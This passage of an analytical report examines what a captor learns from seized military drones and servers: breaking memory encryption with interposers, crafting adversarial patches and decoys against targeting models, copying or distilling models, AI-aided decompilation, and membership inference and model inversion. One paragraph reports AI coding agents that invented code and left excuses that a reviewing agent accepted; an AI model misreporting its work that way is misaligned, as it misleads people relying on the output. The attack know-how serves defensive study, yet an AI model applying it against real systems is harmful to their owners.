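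Neither design was among the seven that Zhou and colleagues analyzed. Their attack exploits columns that survive intact, so it shouldn't work directly against Amulet, which mixes them. Mao and colleagues give a mathematical proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals, but it assumes that nobody can see inside the protected environment. Earlier designs came with security arguments too, so independent attempts to break Amulet would be a better test of its security than the proof alone.

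The graphics processor on a captured drone would handle only weights disguised in this way, so measuring its emissions would reveal nothing that the captor couldn't already read in memory. He could still run the model on the drone and collect its answers, which Amulet is not designed to prevent.

### Servers whose memory can be tapped

A server in a command post has room for a large language model, and recent server chips can protect far more memory than a phone or laptop can. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, Intel, AMD and Nvidia now offer protection for entire virtual machines or graphics processors, designed to work even if someone controls the rest of the system. Cloud companies use this protection to assure customers that the companies' staff can't read their data.

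In 2025, researchers defeated this protection with cheap devices called interposers, which sit between a memory module and its slot and can observe or alter the traffic to the processor. That traffic is encrypted, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. Someone who watches for repeated values can work out what some of them stand for without breaking the cipher.

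The Battering RAM interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address he controls. It cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of its designers work, and it works only with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works with the newer DDR5, and its interposer cost less than $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts, SecurityWeek reported. The attacker must also take over the core of the operating system. After that, the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

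TEE.fail can also extract the keys that Intel servers use to sign attestations. With these keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and an owner who trusts the signature will send secrets to that machine.

The chipmakers replied that they had never promised protection against such physical attacks. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are "out of scope". Intel (2025) gave a similar answer about Battering RAM and a related attack, and declined to list them in the public catalog of security flaws. It noted that some newer Xeon processors have an integrity check that helps against Battering RAM's manipulation of memory addresses.

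This is a defensible position for a cloud company, which can lock and guard its buildings. For an army, it excludes the case that matters, because an enemy that captures a command post has unlimited physical access to the hardware. A fix would require new encryption circuits in the processor, and *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for them as of 2026. Intel once sold consumer chips that encrypted the same data differently each time, but it discontinued them, partly because they were slow.

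Some attacks don't need an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's Milan server processors. The processor derives its attestation keys from that secret, so the owner can't fix the damage by changing a password.

A captured server has one advantage over a server in a dishonest data center, because the captor normally has to shut it down to fit an interposer, which erases its working memory. He gains only what the server loads when he restarts it, and as with a drone, that depends on where the disk key comes from. If the server fetches its key from headquarters after sending an attestation, the captor may be able to get the key by forging the attestation, until headquarters cancels the server's credentials. The owner should therefore treat protected server hardware as a defense against hackers and dishonest insiders,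 and should not rely on it after a capture.

Most drones are less exposed to these interposers because the memory in a small AI module is usually soldered to the board, which leaves no slot for one. A skilled laboratory could still try to reach the connections, but none of the researchers tested this.

### What a captor would try first

Researchers have put a lot of work into protecting weights. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed papers, published from 2019 to 2025, on attacks and defenses for AI that runs on the user's own device. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defense papers dealt with theft of the model or other intellectual property. About a third of the attack papers dealt with inputs designed to fool a model, but none of the defense papers did. These counts suggest that a captor will find weights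 better defended than the model's behavior, but they don't measure how well the defenses work, and the disguises that failed in 2026 came from leading conferences.

A sensible captor would look for a mistake in how the builder set up the drone before trying an antenna or an interposer. The mistake could be an open port, a sample key, secure boot left off, or an old version of the start-up software with a published flaw. Any of these could give him an exact copy of the weights in hours or days, and the same mistake would probably be in every other drone of that type.

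If the builder made no such mistake, the next step depends on what the captor wants. To learn what the model recognizes, he can run the drone and watch how it responds, which requires little equipment. To get the weights themselves, a state laboratory would probably try to get the disk key first. Measuring the weights one by one would be the last resort, because it has worked on real hardware only for the first layers of a network, and the owner might well replace the model before a laboratory could recover all of it that way.

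## Does holding one model help an enemy fool the rest of the fleet?

A captor who has a drone's model, or just a drone that still runs it, can look for inputs that make the model fail. Every other drone with the same weights will fail in the same way on the same picture. The captor might find a pattern that keeps a tank off the drone's list of targets, or a cheap object that the drone mistakes for a tank. But an enemy can develop these tricks on a public detector without capturing anything, so the value of the capture depends on how much better the tricks work when they are developed on the exact weights.

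### How the weights show what to change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker looks for a small change that increases the model's error as much as possible, and can calculate the direction of that change from the model's weights.

A toy classifier takes in the brightness of three pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies them by the weights 2, −3 and 1, adds the results, and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. If the pixels are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the total is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.7 = 0.5, so the classifier reports a vehicle. Suppose an attacker who wants to hide the vehicle can change each pixel by at most 0.1.

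| What the attacker does | New pixels | Total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightens everything, without any model | 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5 | Vehicle |
| Uses the exact weights | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | −0.1 | No vehicle |
| Uses a similar model, with weights 1.5, −2 and 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | −0.1 | No vehicle |
| Uses a less similar model, with weights 1.5, −2 and −0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.1 | Vehicle |

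An attacker who has the exact weights darkens the two pixels with positive weights and brightens the one with a negative weight, so every change lowers the total. There are eight ways to move all three pixels by 0.1, and only this one hides the vehicle. An attacker who has only the similar model would choose the same changes, because its weights have the same signs. Researchers call it transfer when an attack designed on one model also works on another.

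*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the general method. In the notation of *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the change to the picture is

r = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y is the correct answer, θ is the weights, and J is the model's error. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, shows how fast the error would grow as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker keeps only the plus and minus signs and multiplies them by ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. In the toy example, this moves the total by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6. A photograph has millions of numbers instead of three, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the total. One network in the 2014 paper got 89.4 percent of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

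Real networks are less linear than the toy example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that their output bends more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, so the gradient is only a rough guide for one big step. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

### Exact weights, a similar model or no model

An attacker who has the model's weights and structure can carry out a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, he can at most send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report, measured how much knowledge between these two extremes helps an attacker. They trained a small model to sort photographs into ten categories, which it did with 73 percent accuracy, and then attacked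 it with the gradient-sign method.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| The exact weights | 8% |
| The structure and the training data | 10% |
| The structure only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, so every attack made the model nearly useless. An attacker who stole the weights did only 10 percentage points better than one who had to collect his own pictures and guess the model's structure. But this was a simple model, and the attacker could change every pixel, which nobody can do to the pictures inside an enemy's drone.

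Changes to whole digital images also transfer well between object detectors. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) describes an attack that cut detectors' average precision, a standard accuracy score, by about 93 percent when it targeted them directly. Images altered to fool the public detector YOLOv8x also fooled three detectors with other designs, with success rates of 74 to 84 percent.

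The owner of a tank has to change the scene rather than the image, usually with a printed pattern called a patch. Patches transfer much less evenly. In *AdvSerial* (2026), which tested pedestrian detection, a patch designed on YOLOv5 worked against YOLOv2 87 percent of the time, but patches designed on YOLO models worked against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different structure, only 4 to 30 percent of the time. *SwitchPatch* (2025) reports about 50 percent success between two YOLO versions in its better scenarios, and 22 to 31 percent from YOLO to another design. The two papers used different tests, so their rates aren't comparable, but in both, patches worked much less often against detectors from a different family than the one they were designed on.

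Military developers often start from a public model, which makes it easier to guess which model family the target came from. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) adapted public image models from 21 families into 352 classifiers, then attacked each classifier using only the public model it was built from. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), which covers the same work, reports that having the public weights was "functionally equivalent" to knowing all the other details of how the target was made.

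Retraining more of a downloaded model helps somewhat. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) tested models that classify brain-wave recordings. At the middle attack strength, accuracy fell to 26 percent for models whose developers had trained only a new final layer and to 49 percent for fully retrained models. Nobody has shown that detectors on drones would behave the same way, but a developer who downloads a model and adapts it lightly should assume that the enemy can practice attacks on the original.

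An attacker without a suitable model can try many patterns and keep the ones that work. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports success rates of 78 percent on a YOLO detector, 90 percent on Faster R-CNN and 59 percent on a newer design called YOLOS. The patches were digital, and finding one took from fewer than ten to about a thousand trial images, depending on the detector and the settings.

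An enemy who hasn't captured a drone can't run such trials, because he sees only which vehicles the drones attack. If he captures one that is locked but still works, he can run them slowly by showing it pictures and watching how it responds, even if the weights stay encrypted.

An enemy who already knows which public detector the fleet's model came from probably gains only moderately from having the exact weights. If he doesn't know, he can find out from a captured drone, and for patches that may help him more than the last few percentage points of success rate he would gain from the exact weights. The exact model also lets him test a design before relying on it to protect a vehicle, which he can't do reliably with a public detector.

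### From digital images to real vehicles

Den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, pasted patches onto digital aerial pictures of airplanes and left printing the patches for later work. Patches much smaller than a plane could hide the whole plane from a detector, while random patterns of the same size had much less effect. The patches cut the detector's performance by 47 percent, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022).

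The best evidence that a printed patch can work from the air comes from Australia. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put patterns on or around three real cars and filmed the cars from a building at a height of 40 meters and from a drone at 60 meters. The roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 meters. The researchers had the exact weights of the detector, a version of YOLOv3. The detector's confidence that an object was present fell to between 20 and 75 percent of its usual level.

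The results varied from car to car. In the car park, confidence fell to 21 percent of normal for a blue car in the shade, but only to 75 percent for a white car in the sun. On the street, the patch on a parked white car worked better in shade than in sun, while light made no difference for a gray one. Strips on the ground around the car did better than roof patches in digital tests but worse outdoors.

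*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites Du and colleagues in its table of outdoor results and repeats their figures, so it does not independently confirm them. In its digital test, a roof patch cut the detector's average precision from 56 to 6 percent, but a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20 percent, so much of the effect came from covering the roof.

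*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports nearly the opposite result from a test in the California desert. The researchers attached patches 1.2 meters square to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed from a drone, mostly at about 120 meters. In digital images, their larger patch had cut one detector's average precision from 45 percent to zero, but in the drone footage they couldn't find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues, who describe the same test, report that at about 30 meters the patches made detectors split the Jeep into two objects, but that this effect disappeared higher up.

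Patch size probably explains much of the disagreement. Hartnett and colleagues designed some patches to cover a 48-meter-wide square in satellite images, then printed them 1.2 meters wide. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size was enough to remove its effect. Du and colleagues designed theirs for the right size and distance, using hundreds of pictures of the same street or car park. An enemy would need to know roughly where and from what height the drone will see the vehicle.

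More recent work also found little benefit for the attacker. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated roof decals that a real printer could produce. They tested four detectors and had the exact weights of one. On each detector, the decal hid at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles than a comparison decal of the same size.

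The decals did better against a different kind of model, which labels every pixel in the picture, but their success depended heavily on the height and angle of the view. From nearly straight above, they succeeded 69 percent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 meters, but only 4 percent at 50 to 63 meters. Over all heights, the success rate fell from 29 percent within 10 degrees of straight down to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light mattered less, with 17 percent success in the morning and 11 percent in the evening.

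Shrestha and colleagues also photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. The decals did not succeed in any of the 21 usable pairs of pictures. With so few pictures, the true success rate could still be as high as 13 percent, and the researchers warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors. Tests on full-size vehicles are rare. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars for its real-world tests.

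A model is much easier to fool in one known view. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate decal for each of 24 pictures, all 24 succeeded, compared with 10 for a single decal meant to work on every vehicle. So a patch makes most sense on a stationary object, such as a parked aircraft, if the enemy can predict the drone's approach. An attack drone's final dive also brings its camera close enough to make out the pattern, although the view changes quickly.

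Video gives the drone many chances to detect the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a patch that worked in 99 percent of frames would still fail about once every 3.3 seconds. The calculation assumes that failures are evenly spread. Neighboring frames look almost the same, so real failures would probably come in clusters, and the patch might hide the vehicle for longer stretches.

A bright patch can also give the vehicle away. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), most patches were easier to detect than the vehicles they were supposed to hide. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that practical textures worked less well than unrestricted ones, but that also changing the vehicle's shape made up most of the difference. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) proposes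 patterns that use a fixed set of colors and look more like ordinary military camouflage.

Infrared cameras record heat, so a pattern that exists only in colored ink mostly disappears. But Chinese researchers have hidden people from infrared detectors at ground level, using a board of small light bulbs in 2021 and clothing with patches of insulation in 2022. A vehicle seen from the air is a different problem, because its engine and exhaust heat up and cool down as it drives and stops.

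### Decoys, and learning what the model misses

A patch can also create false targets. Hartnett and colleagues' patches set off many false detections in digital images and in close-up photographs of the prints, but not in the drone footage. Even if a patch worked from the air, an inflatable or wooden tank could be the better decoy because it can fool human operators as well. The decoy's builder could still use the captured model to find out which details matter. If a box with a pipe on it scores as high as a careful replica, the builder can make many more decoys for the same money.

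An army that captures a model may benefit most from running it on thousands of pictures of its own equipment to see what the model misses. The model might fail on trucks under netting, or on tanks with metal cages welded over their turrets. The army could then use more nets or cages instead of printing patches. These would probably keep working better than a patch when the distance and light change, because they don't depend on fine detail in a pattern. Ukrainian experts learned something similar from the Molniya's targeting code.

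A captor can also learn from the drone's software how much concealment is enough. In one of Du and colleagues' pictures, strips on the ground lowered the detector's score for a car from 0.914 to 0.288. A drone that acts only on scores above 0.5 would ignore that car, but a drone with a threshold of 0.2 would still attack it.

Zhang and colleagues tested a simple trick of this kind on radar images. A metal corner reflector is a cheap object that sends radar signals straight back, so it shows up as a bright spot. When they simulated one about 30 centimeters wide at the center of each military vehicle, the detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. The researchers still considered this a poor tactic, because the bright spots would attract attention and the owner could retrain the model.

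No public account shows an army using a captured model to design a patch, camouflage or a decoy, but an army that had done so would probably keep it secret.

### Defenses against an attacker who knows about them

An enemy who captures a drone gets both its model and its defenses, and can design attacks that get around both. A defense that works only while it stays secret is therefore little use after a capture. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no papers on defending on-device AI against this problem, so most of the evidence comes from research on models in general.

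In adversarial training, developers train a model on adversarial examples along with the correct answers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes this as the most reliable defense. Researchers routinely test it against attackers who have the weights, and it gives partial protection. By 2024, the best classifiers for small images trained this way correctly classified about 74 percent of altered pictures. The training takes longer and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures.

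Adversarial training also has a drawback for captured devices. *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarial examples made on models hardened this way transferred significantly better to other models than those made on ordinary models. An enemy who captured one hardened model might therefore be able to use it against the owner's other models.

A less demanding version prepares the model for one expected attack. *TransferBreaker* (2026) trained speech-recognition models on attacks designed against the public model they came from. Against an enemy who had only the public model, this protected them better than standard adversarial training did. A captor also has the adapted model, so he can design a new attack against it. In the radar test, retraining on images with reflectors brought average precision back up from 32 to 56 percent, but Zhang and colleagues didn't let the attacker try a different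 attack afterwards.

Other defenses look for the patch and remove it before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 patch defenses with 94,000 images. Attackers who adapted to a defense could substantially bypass it, although defenses with complex or randomized models were harder to bypass. Randomness makes sense for a drone because a captor can read the program but can't predict the next random number. The extra processing may take too long on a small drone.

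Combining sensors makes the attacker's job harder, since a printed patch doesn't change what a radar receives. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining them but didn't test this against an attacker who tried to fool all the sensors at once. In 2023, another Chinese team hid people from both ordinary and infrared detectors with a single patch of insulating material, so those two sensors aren't enough. Radar would be harder to fool with a patch, but it adds weight and cost to a cheap drone.

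The software that combines the sensors' data can also fail without an attack. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and laser scanner, but its software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.

Giving each drone a different model makes an attack developed on a captured one less likely to fool the rest. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (2021) tested this with traffic sign classifiers. An attack found on one copy worked on another 6.5 percent of the time when the researchers trained the copies separately, but only 0.5 percent of the time when they instead rewrote some of each copy's parameters to give it its own weak points. Rewriting needs no extra training, so an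 army could do it for thousands of drones.

Those rates are for an attacker who has one copy and doesn't try to make his attack work on others. In a 2023 follow-up, the same research group let several buyers combine their copies. As more buyers did so, their attacks depended less on the added weak points and more on the original model that all the copies shared. An enemy who captures twenty drones could combine their models in the same way.

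Models with different structures should be harder to fool with the same attack, as the weak transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN suggests. But *AdvSerial* also reports that patches designed on a third type of detector fooled YOLO models about 74 percent of the time. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which compared 60 detectors of fake images, warns that a low success rate for attacks built on one model can hide weaknesses that attacks built on another would expose. An owner who relies on diversity has to test many combinations, then validate and maintain every model in use.

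The owner can also replace the model after a loss. Zhang and colleagues tried preparing spares by splitting the training data among three models and keeping two in reserve. Each model was weaker because it learned from less data. Against an attacker who knew nothing about them, the three models kept only 10 to 12 percent accuracy, compared with 18 percent for one trained on all the data. Replacing a stolen model with a spare would therefore have raised accuracy under attack from 8 percent to at most 12 percent.

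Those attacks changed every pixel, and a patch should lose more of its effect when the model changes. To get the most from a replacement, the owner should train it on all the data but give it a different structure and start from a different public model. This takes more work than retraining the old model, and the owner has to notice that a drone is missing before switching to the replacement. The replacement also has to stay off the drones until it is needed, because an enemy who captured a drone carrying both models could prepare for the switch in advance.

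## Can a captor copy the model or learn what it was trained on?

Replacing the fleet's model protects the remaining drones, but the captor keeps the old one. He can build it into his own weapons or search it for traces of the pictures and documents the owner used to train it.

### Copying the file

If the captor can read the drone's storage, he can copy the weights as easily as any other file. To run the model, he also needs its structure, which is often in the same file, and the steps that prepare each picture. For example, a model trained on brightness values from 0 to 1 gives useless answers if it receives values from 0 to 255. He also needs the list that matches the model's output numbers to names such as "truck". The drone has to carry all of this because it uses it in flight.

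Engineers often compile a model for one type of chip to make it faster, and the compiled file may not run on any other type. If the chip is sold commercially, the captor can buy one.

Models can often be copied from phone apps, because anyone who downloads an app also gets the model inside it. One team searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models, according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues. Another team's tool reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps for new purposes, despite encryption and disguised code. It found the code in each app that prepared the input and ran the model, and reused that code. A captor who got past a drone's protections could do much the same with its software.

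Retraining a copied model is harder than running it. *THEMIS* (2025) explains that TFLite, the most common format for models on phones and small devices, is read-only and supports only inference. But Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool that converted 92.6 percent of 244 TFLite models from real apps back into an editable form. The conversion also exposed the gradients that an attacker needs to design adversarial examples. Attacks that used these gradients succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for ordinary black-box attacks. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports recovering nearly identical models from 12 compiled programs. Its method was less accurate on models with weights rounded to smaller number formats, which are common on drones.

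A captured targeting model is less useful to the captor because its owner trained it to find the captor's equipment. If Russia copied a Ukrainian model that detects Russian tanks, it could immediately use the model to test camouflage, but to attack Ukrainian vehicles it would have to train the model further on pictures of them. That would still take far fewer pictures than training a new model from scratch, because the copied model has already learned what vehicles look like from above, in bad light and half hidden by trees. It might also recognize some Ukrainian tanks already, since both armies use some of the same Soviet-designed types.

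### Imitating a model from its answers

A captor who can run the model but can't read its weights can train an imitation. The toy classifier from the discussion of adversarial examples multiplied three pixels by the weights 2, −3 and 1, and reported a vehicle if the total was above zero. If it displays the total, three pictures are enough to reveal the weights. A picture with only the first pixel lit gives 2, one with only the second gives −3, and one with only the third gives 1. If it displays only "vehicle" or "no vehicle", an imitation with the weights 4, −6 and 2 would give the same answer for every picture, so nobody could tell from the answers which weights the original has.

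A real model has far too many weights to work out this way, so the captor shows it many pictures, records its answers, and trains his own model to give the same answers. He doesn't need to know the original's structure, and he can choose one that suits his own chips. But his copy is reliable only for the kinds of pictures he tried. If he didn't try any of vehicles in snow, for example, he can't know how the original responds to them.

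The original weights are therefore more useful to a captor than the model's answers, as the tests of partly protected models showed. An imitation trained on those answers may still be good enough for designing attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained imitations of the models in ten real apps and used them to design adversarial examples, which fooled the originals 66.6 percent of the time on average.

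The captor of a locked drone can get few outputs from its model and has to infer them from what the drone does. Anyone with an account can query a commercial language model and train another model on its outputs, so imitating one requires no capture. Developers call this technique distillation and routinely use it to make small models from their own large ones. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. The review found that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train their own.

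In one of these papers, a Chinese military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit wanted help with sensitive source code but considered foreign models unsuitable for classified material. It had GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used them to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Sunny Cheung, who analyzed more than 60 of the papers for Jamestown, told Reuters that the researchers also wanted the models' reasoning steps, which are harder to teach than correct answers.

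AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries the same Reuters article, includes examples closer to the battlefield. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image model so that a drone could navigate and choose targets after losing its link. The Academy of Military Sciences did something similar to recognize targets in simulated naval operations. The article doesn't say that either project started from an American model, and developers routinely distill their own models.

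The papers show that Chinese military researchers use this method, but not how well the resulting systems work. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, the two American models the article names, were already old in 2026. China rejects the American accusations of improper copying and says US companies have done the same. Still, a country that wants a capable language model for its headquarters has an easier way to get one than capturing a command post.

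### What a copy is worth

The value of a copied model depends on what the captor could already get elsewhere. If the military developer started from a public detector or an open-weight language model, the captor gains mainly what the developer added. The weights of a closed commercial model would be valuable even without any military tuning, because the company spent heavily on training the model and doesn't let anyone download it.

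A targeting model gains its added value from training on images of real combat. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will train drone models on 500,000 hours of video from the war. A captor who copied the finished model would get much of the benefit of that video without needing the video itself.

Russia would gain relatively little from such a copy, since it has plenty of drone video from the same war. But it could give or sell the model to a country that hasn't fought a war like this one and so has no comparable video.

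Copying the model also doesn't give a captor the means to update it. When a new type of vehicle appears, the model's owner can collect pictures of it, label them and retrain. The captor has to build the same operation or wait to capture a newer drone.

### Rebuilding the software with AI

The captor gets both the model and the program that runs it, usually as machine code, which a processor can execute but people find very hard to read. Decompilation turns machine code back into readable source code, but it used to take so much skilled labor that few people attempted it on a large program.

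AI has made it much easier to reverse-engineer software. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists rebuilt the source code of games, announced its closure on October 15. A moderately sized game used to take several volunteers years. The site's administrator wrote that AI now did the work so easily that it had broken the community. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a reverse-engineering test built from private programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 88 percent of the challenges on its first attempt, compared with 55.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

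Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes spending three months rebuilding a first-person shooter with AI agents. In the first month, three agents rewrote about 80 percent of the game while a fourth reviewed their code, and the game started up and loaded its maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong because the agents had invented some logic and omitted other parts. The reviewing agent accepted the excuses the others wrote in their comments. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test of whether each rebuilt function matched the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 83 percent of the functions matched byte for byte by October.

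TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* calls the original program an "answer key" because an agent can compile its version, compare the result with the original and try again for hours without a person checking its work. Anyone who captures a drone with readable storage also has the original program to compare against, but an exact match requires the compiler and settings that the drone's developers used.

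According to TechSpot, volunteers had already worked on several of the famous games for five or six years, and AI's role was mostly to finish their work. Nobody has done that groundwork for a military drone, but many cheap drones use open-source flight software, which gives a captor a good start. A captor also needs only the parts of the program that control the drone's behavior or contain flaws he can exploit.

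A captor who trusted the readable but wrong code, as Heumann did in the first month, might build decoys to exploit a rule that the drone doesn't follow. But the captor can test conclusions on the drone itself. A small team can probably now do work that once needed a state laboratory, and could finish before the owner's next software update. Encrypted storage still prevents this work as long as the captor can't get an unencrypted copy of the program.

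### Was this picture in the training data?

Training images can be more sensitive than the model. They may reveal where the owner's aircraft flew, how sharp the aircraft's cameras are, or that the owner photographed a weapon its enemy thought was hidden.

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular item was in the training data. Models often give slightly higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on. Suppose a detector gives 0.99 to one photograph of a launcher and 0.85 to a very similar one. The first is more likely to have been in the training data, although it may just be a clearer picture.

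Researchers use shadow models to decide what counts as suspiciously confident. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes the original method, from Shokri and colleagues. The attacker trains several models on data he chose himself, so he knows which items were used to train each one. He then trains another model to distinguish their answers on those items from their answers on other items, and applies it to the target. Park and Kang extended this to object detectors in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models* (2020). They drew a detector's predicted boxes onto an empty image and trained the attack model on these drawings. The attack worked on both main types of detector, without access to the weights.

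High success rates for membership inference can mislead. Suppose a captor tests 10,000 photographs, 100 of which were in the training set. A method that catches 90 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would flag 90 photographs correctly and 990 by mistake, so only one in twelve flagged photographs would have been in the training set. A high success rate may also depend on unusual access. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an attack on models of human movement that was up to 92 percent accurate, but the attacker controlled the server that coordinated the training. Researchers still dispute whether membership inference is reliable at all for large language models.

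The captor also needs to have the item already, so he can't use the method to discover an unknown photograph. It would help him most with a narrow question, such as whether the enemy obtained a document that only three of his officers had seen.

### Reconstructing what an image model saw

Model inversion starts from the model instead of a picture. The attacker searches for the input that the model scores highest for a category. For the toy classifier with weights 2, −3 and 1, that is a picture with the first and third pixels fully bright and the second black, which gives the maximum total of 3. The result shows which features raise the classifier's score, but the training data may not have contained such a picture.

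Attackers who try to reconstruct a training photograph by adjusting every pixel freely tend to get noise that the model scores highly but a person can't interpret. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) traces the method from 2015, when attackers adjusted pixels directly, to newer attacks that search only among realistic pictures from an image generator. The newer attacks give much clearer results, but the generator supplies much of the detail, so a convincing picture of a tank may reflect the generator's training pictures more than the target model's.

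In *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) tested model inversion on a military vehicle classifier, with sponsorship from the US Military Academy at West Point. The classifier had five categories (tanks, self-propelled artillery, air defense vehicles and two families of Soviet-designed troop carriers) and was right about 70 percent of the time. The researchers reconstructed 50 images per category, first with a general image generator and then with one trained on the classifier's own training pictures, which a captor wouldn't have.

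| | General generator | Generator trained on the secret pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images that a separate classifier put in the intended category | 100% | 97% |
| Images that a vision-language model labelled correctly from the five names | 26% | 33% |
| Accuracy of a copy trained on the images | 25% | 29% |

The reconstructed images were nearly useless for making a copy. The copy began as a separate classifier with about 70 percent accuracy, and further training on the reconstructed images reduced its accuracy to 25 percent. Random guessing among the five categories would be right about 20 percent of the time.

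The middle row may understate the risk, because the vision-language model correctly identified only 11 percent of real photographs of military vehicles before extra training. The same approach did much better on everyday categories, where a vision-language model picked the right label 70 to 90 percent of the time from images reconstructed from three classifiers. A captor who found no list of categories in the software could therefore learn roughly what a model is for, but probably couldn't tell from such images which variant of a tank the owner had photographed.

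The danger is greater when the training set is tiny. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports an attack that reconstructed one training picture per category from the weights of small-data classifiers. These had been adapted from a public model with as few as 10 to 40 pictures. The attacker trains many similar classifiers on pictures he has, then trains another network to turn a classifier's weights back into one of its training pictures. An army might create a similarly vulnerable model if it hurriedly trained its drones to recognize a new weapon from a few secret photographs. A detector trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures is much less exposed, since each picture has only a small effect on the weights.

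### What language models memorize

A language model is trained to predict the next word, and it can memorize text that appears often enough in its training data. Suppose that data included many copies of an order with the sentence "The code word for the northern crossing is Bluebell". Someone who types the sentence without its last word may get "Bluebell" as the answer.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes early work that extracted hundreds of exact training passages, some of them rare and sensitive, just by prompting a model. Later studies found that larger models memorize more, and that models memorize more of the text that is repeated in their training data. Estimates of the share of training passages that a model memorizes range from 0.1 to 10 percent, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

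Memorization varies widely between models and books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, could reproduce the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from its first few words.

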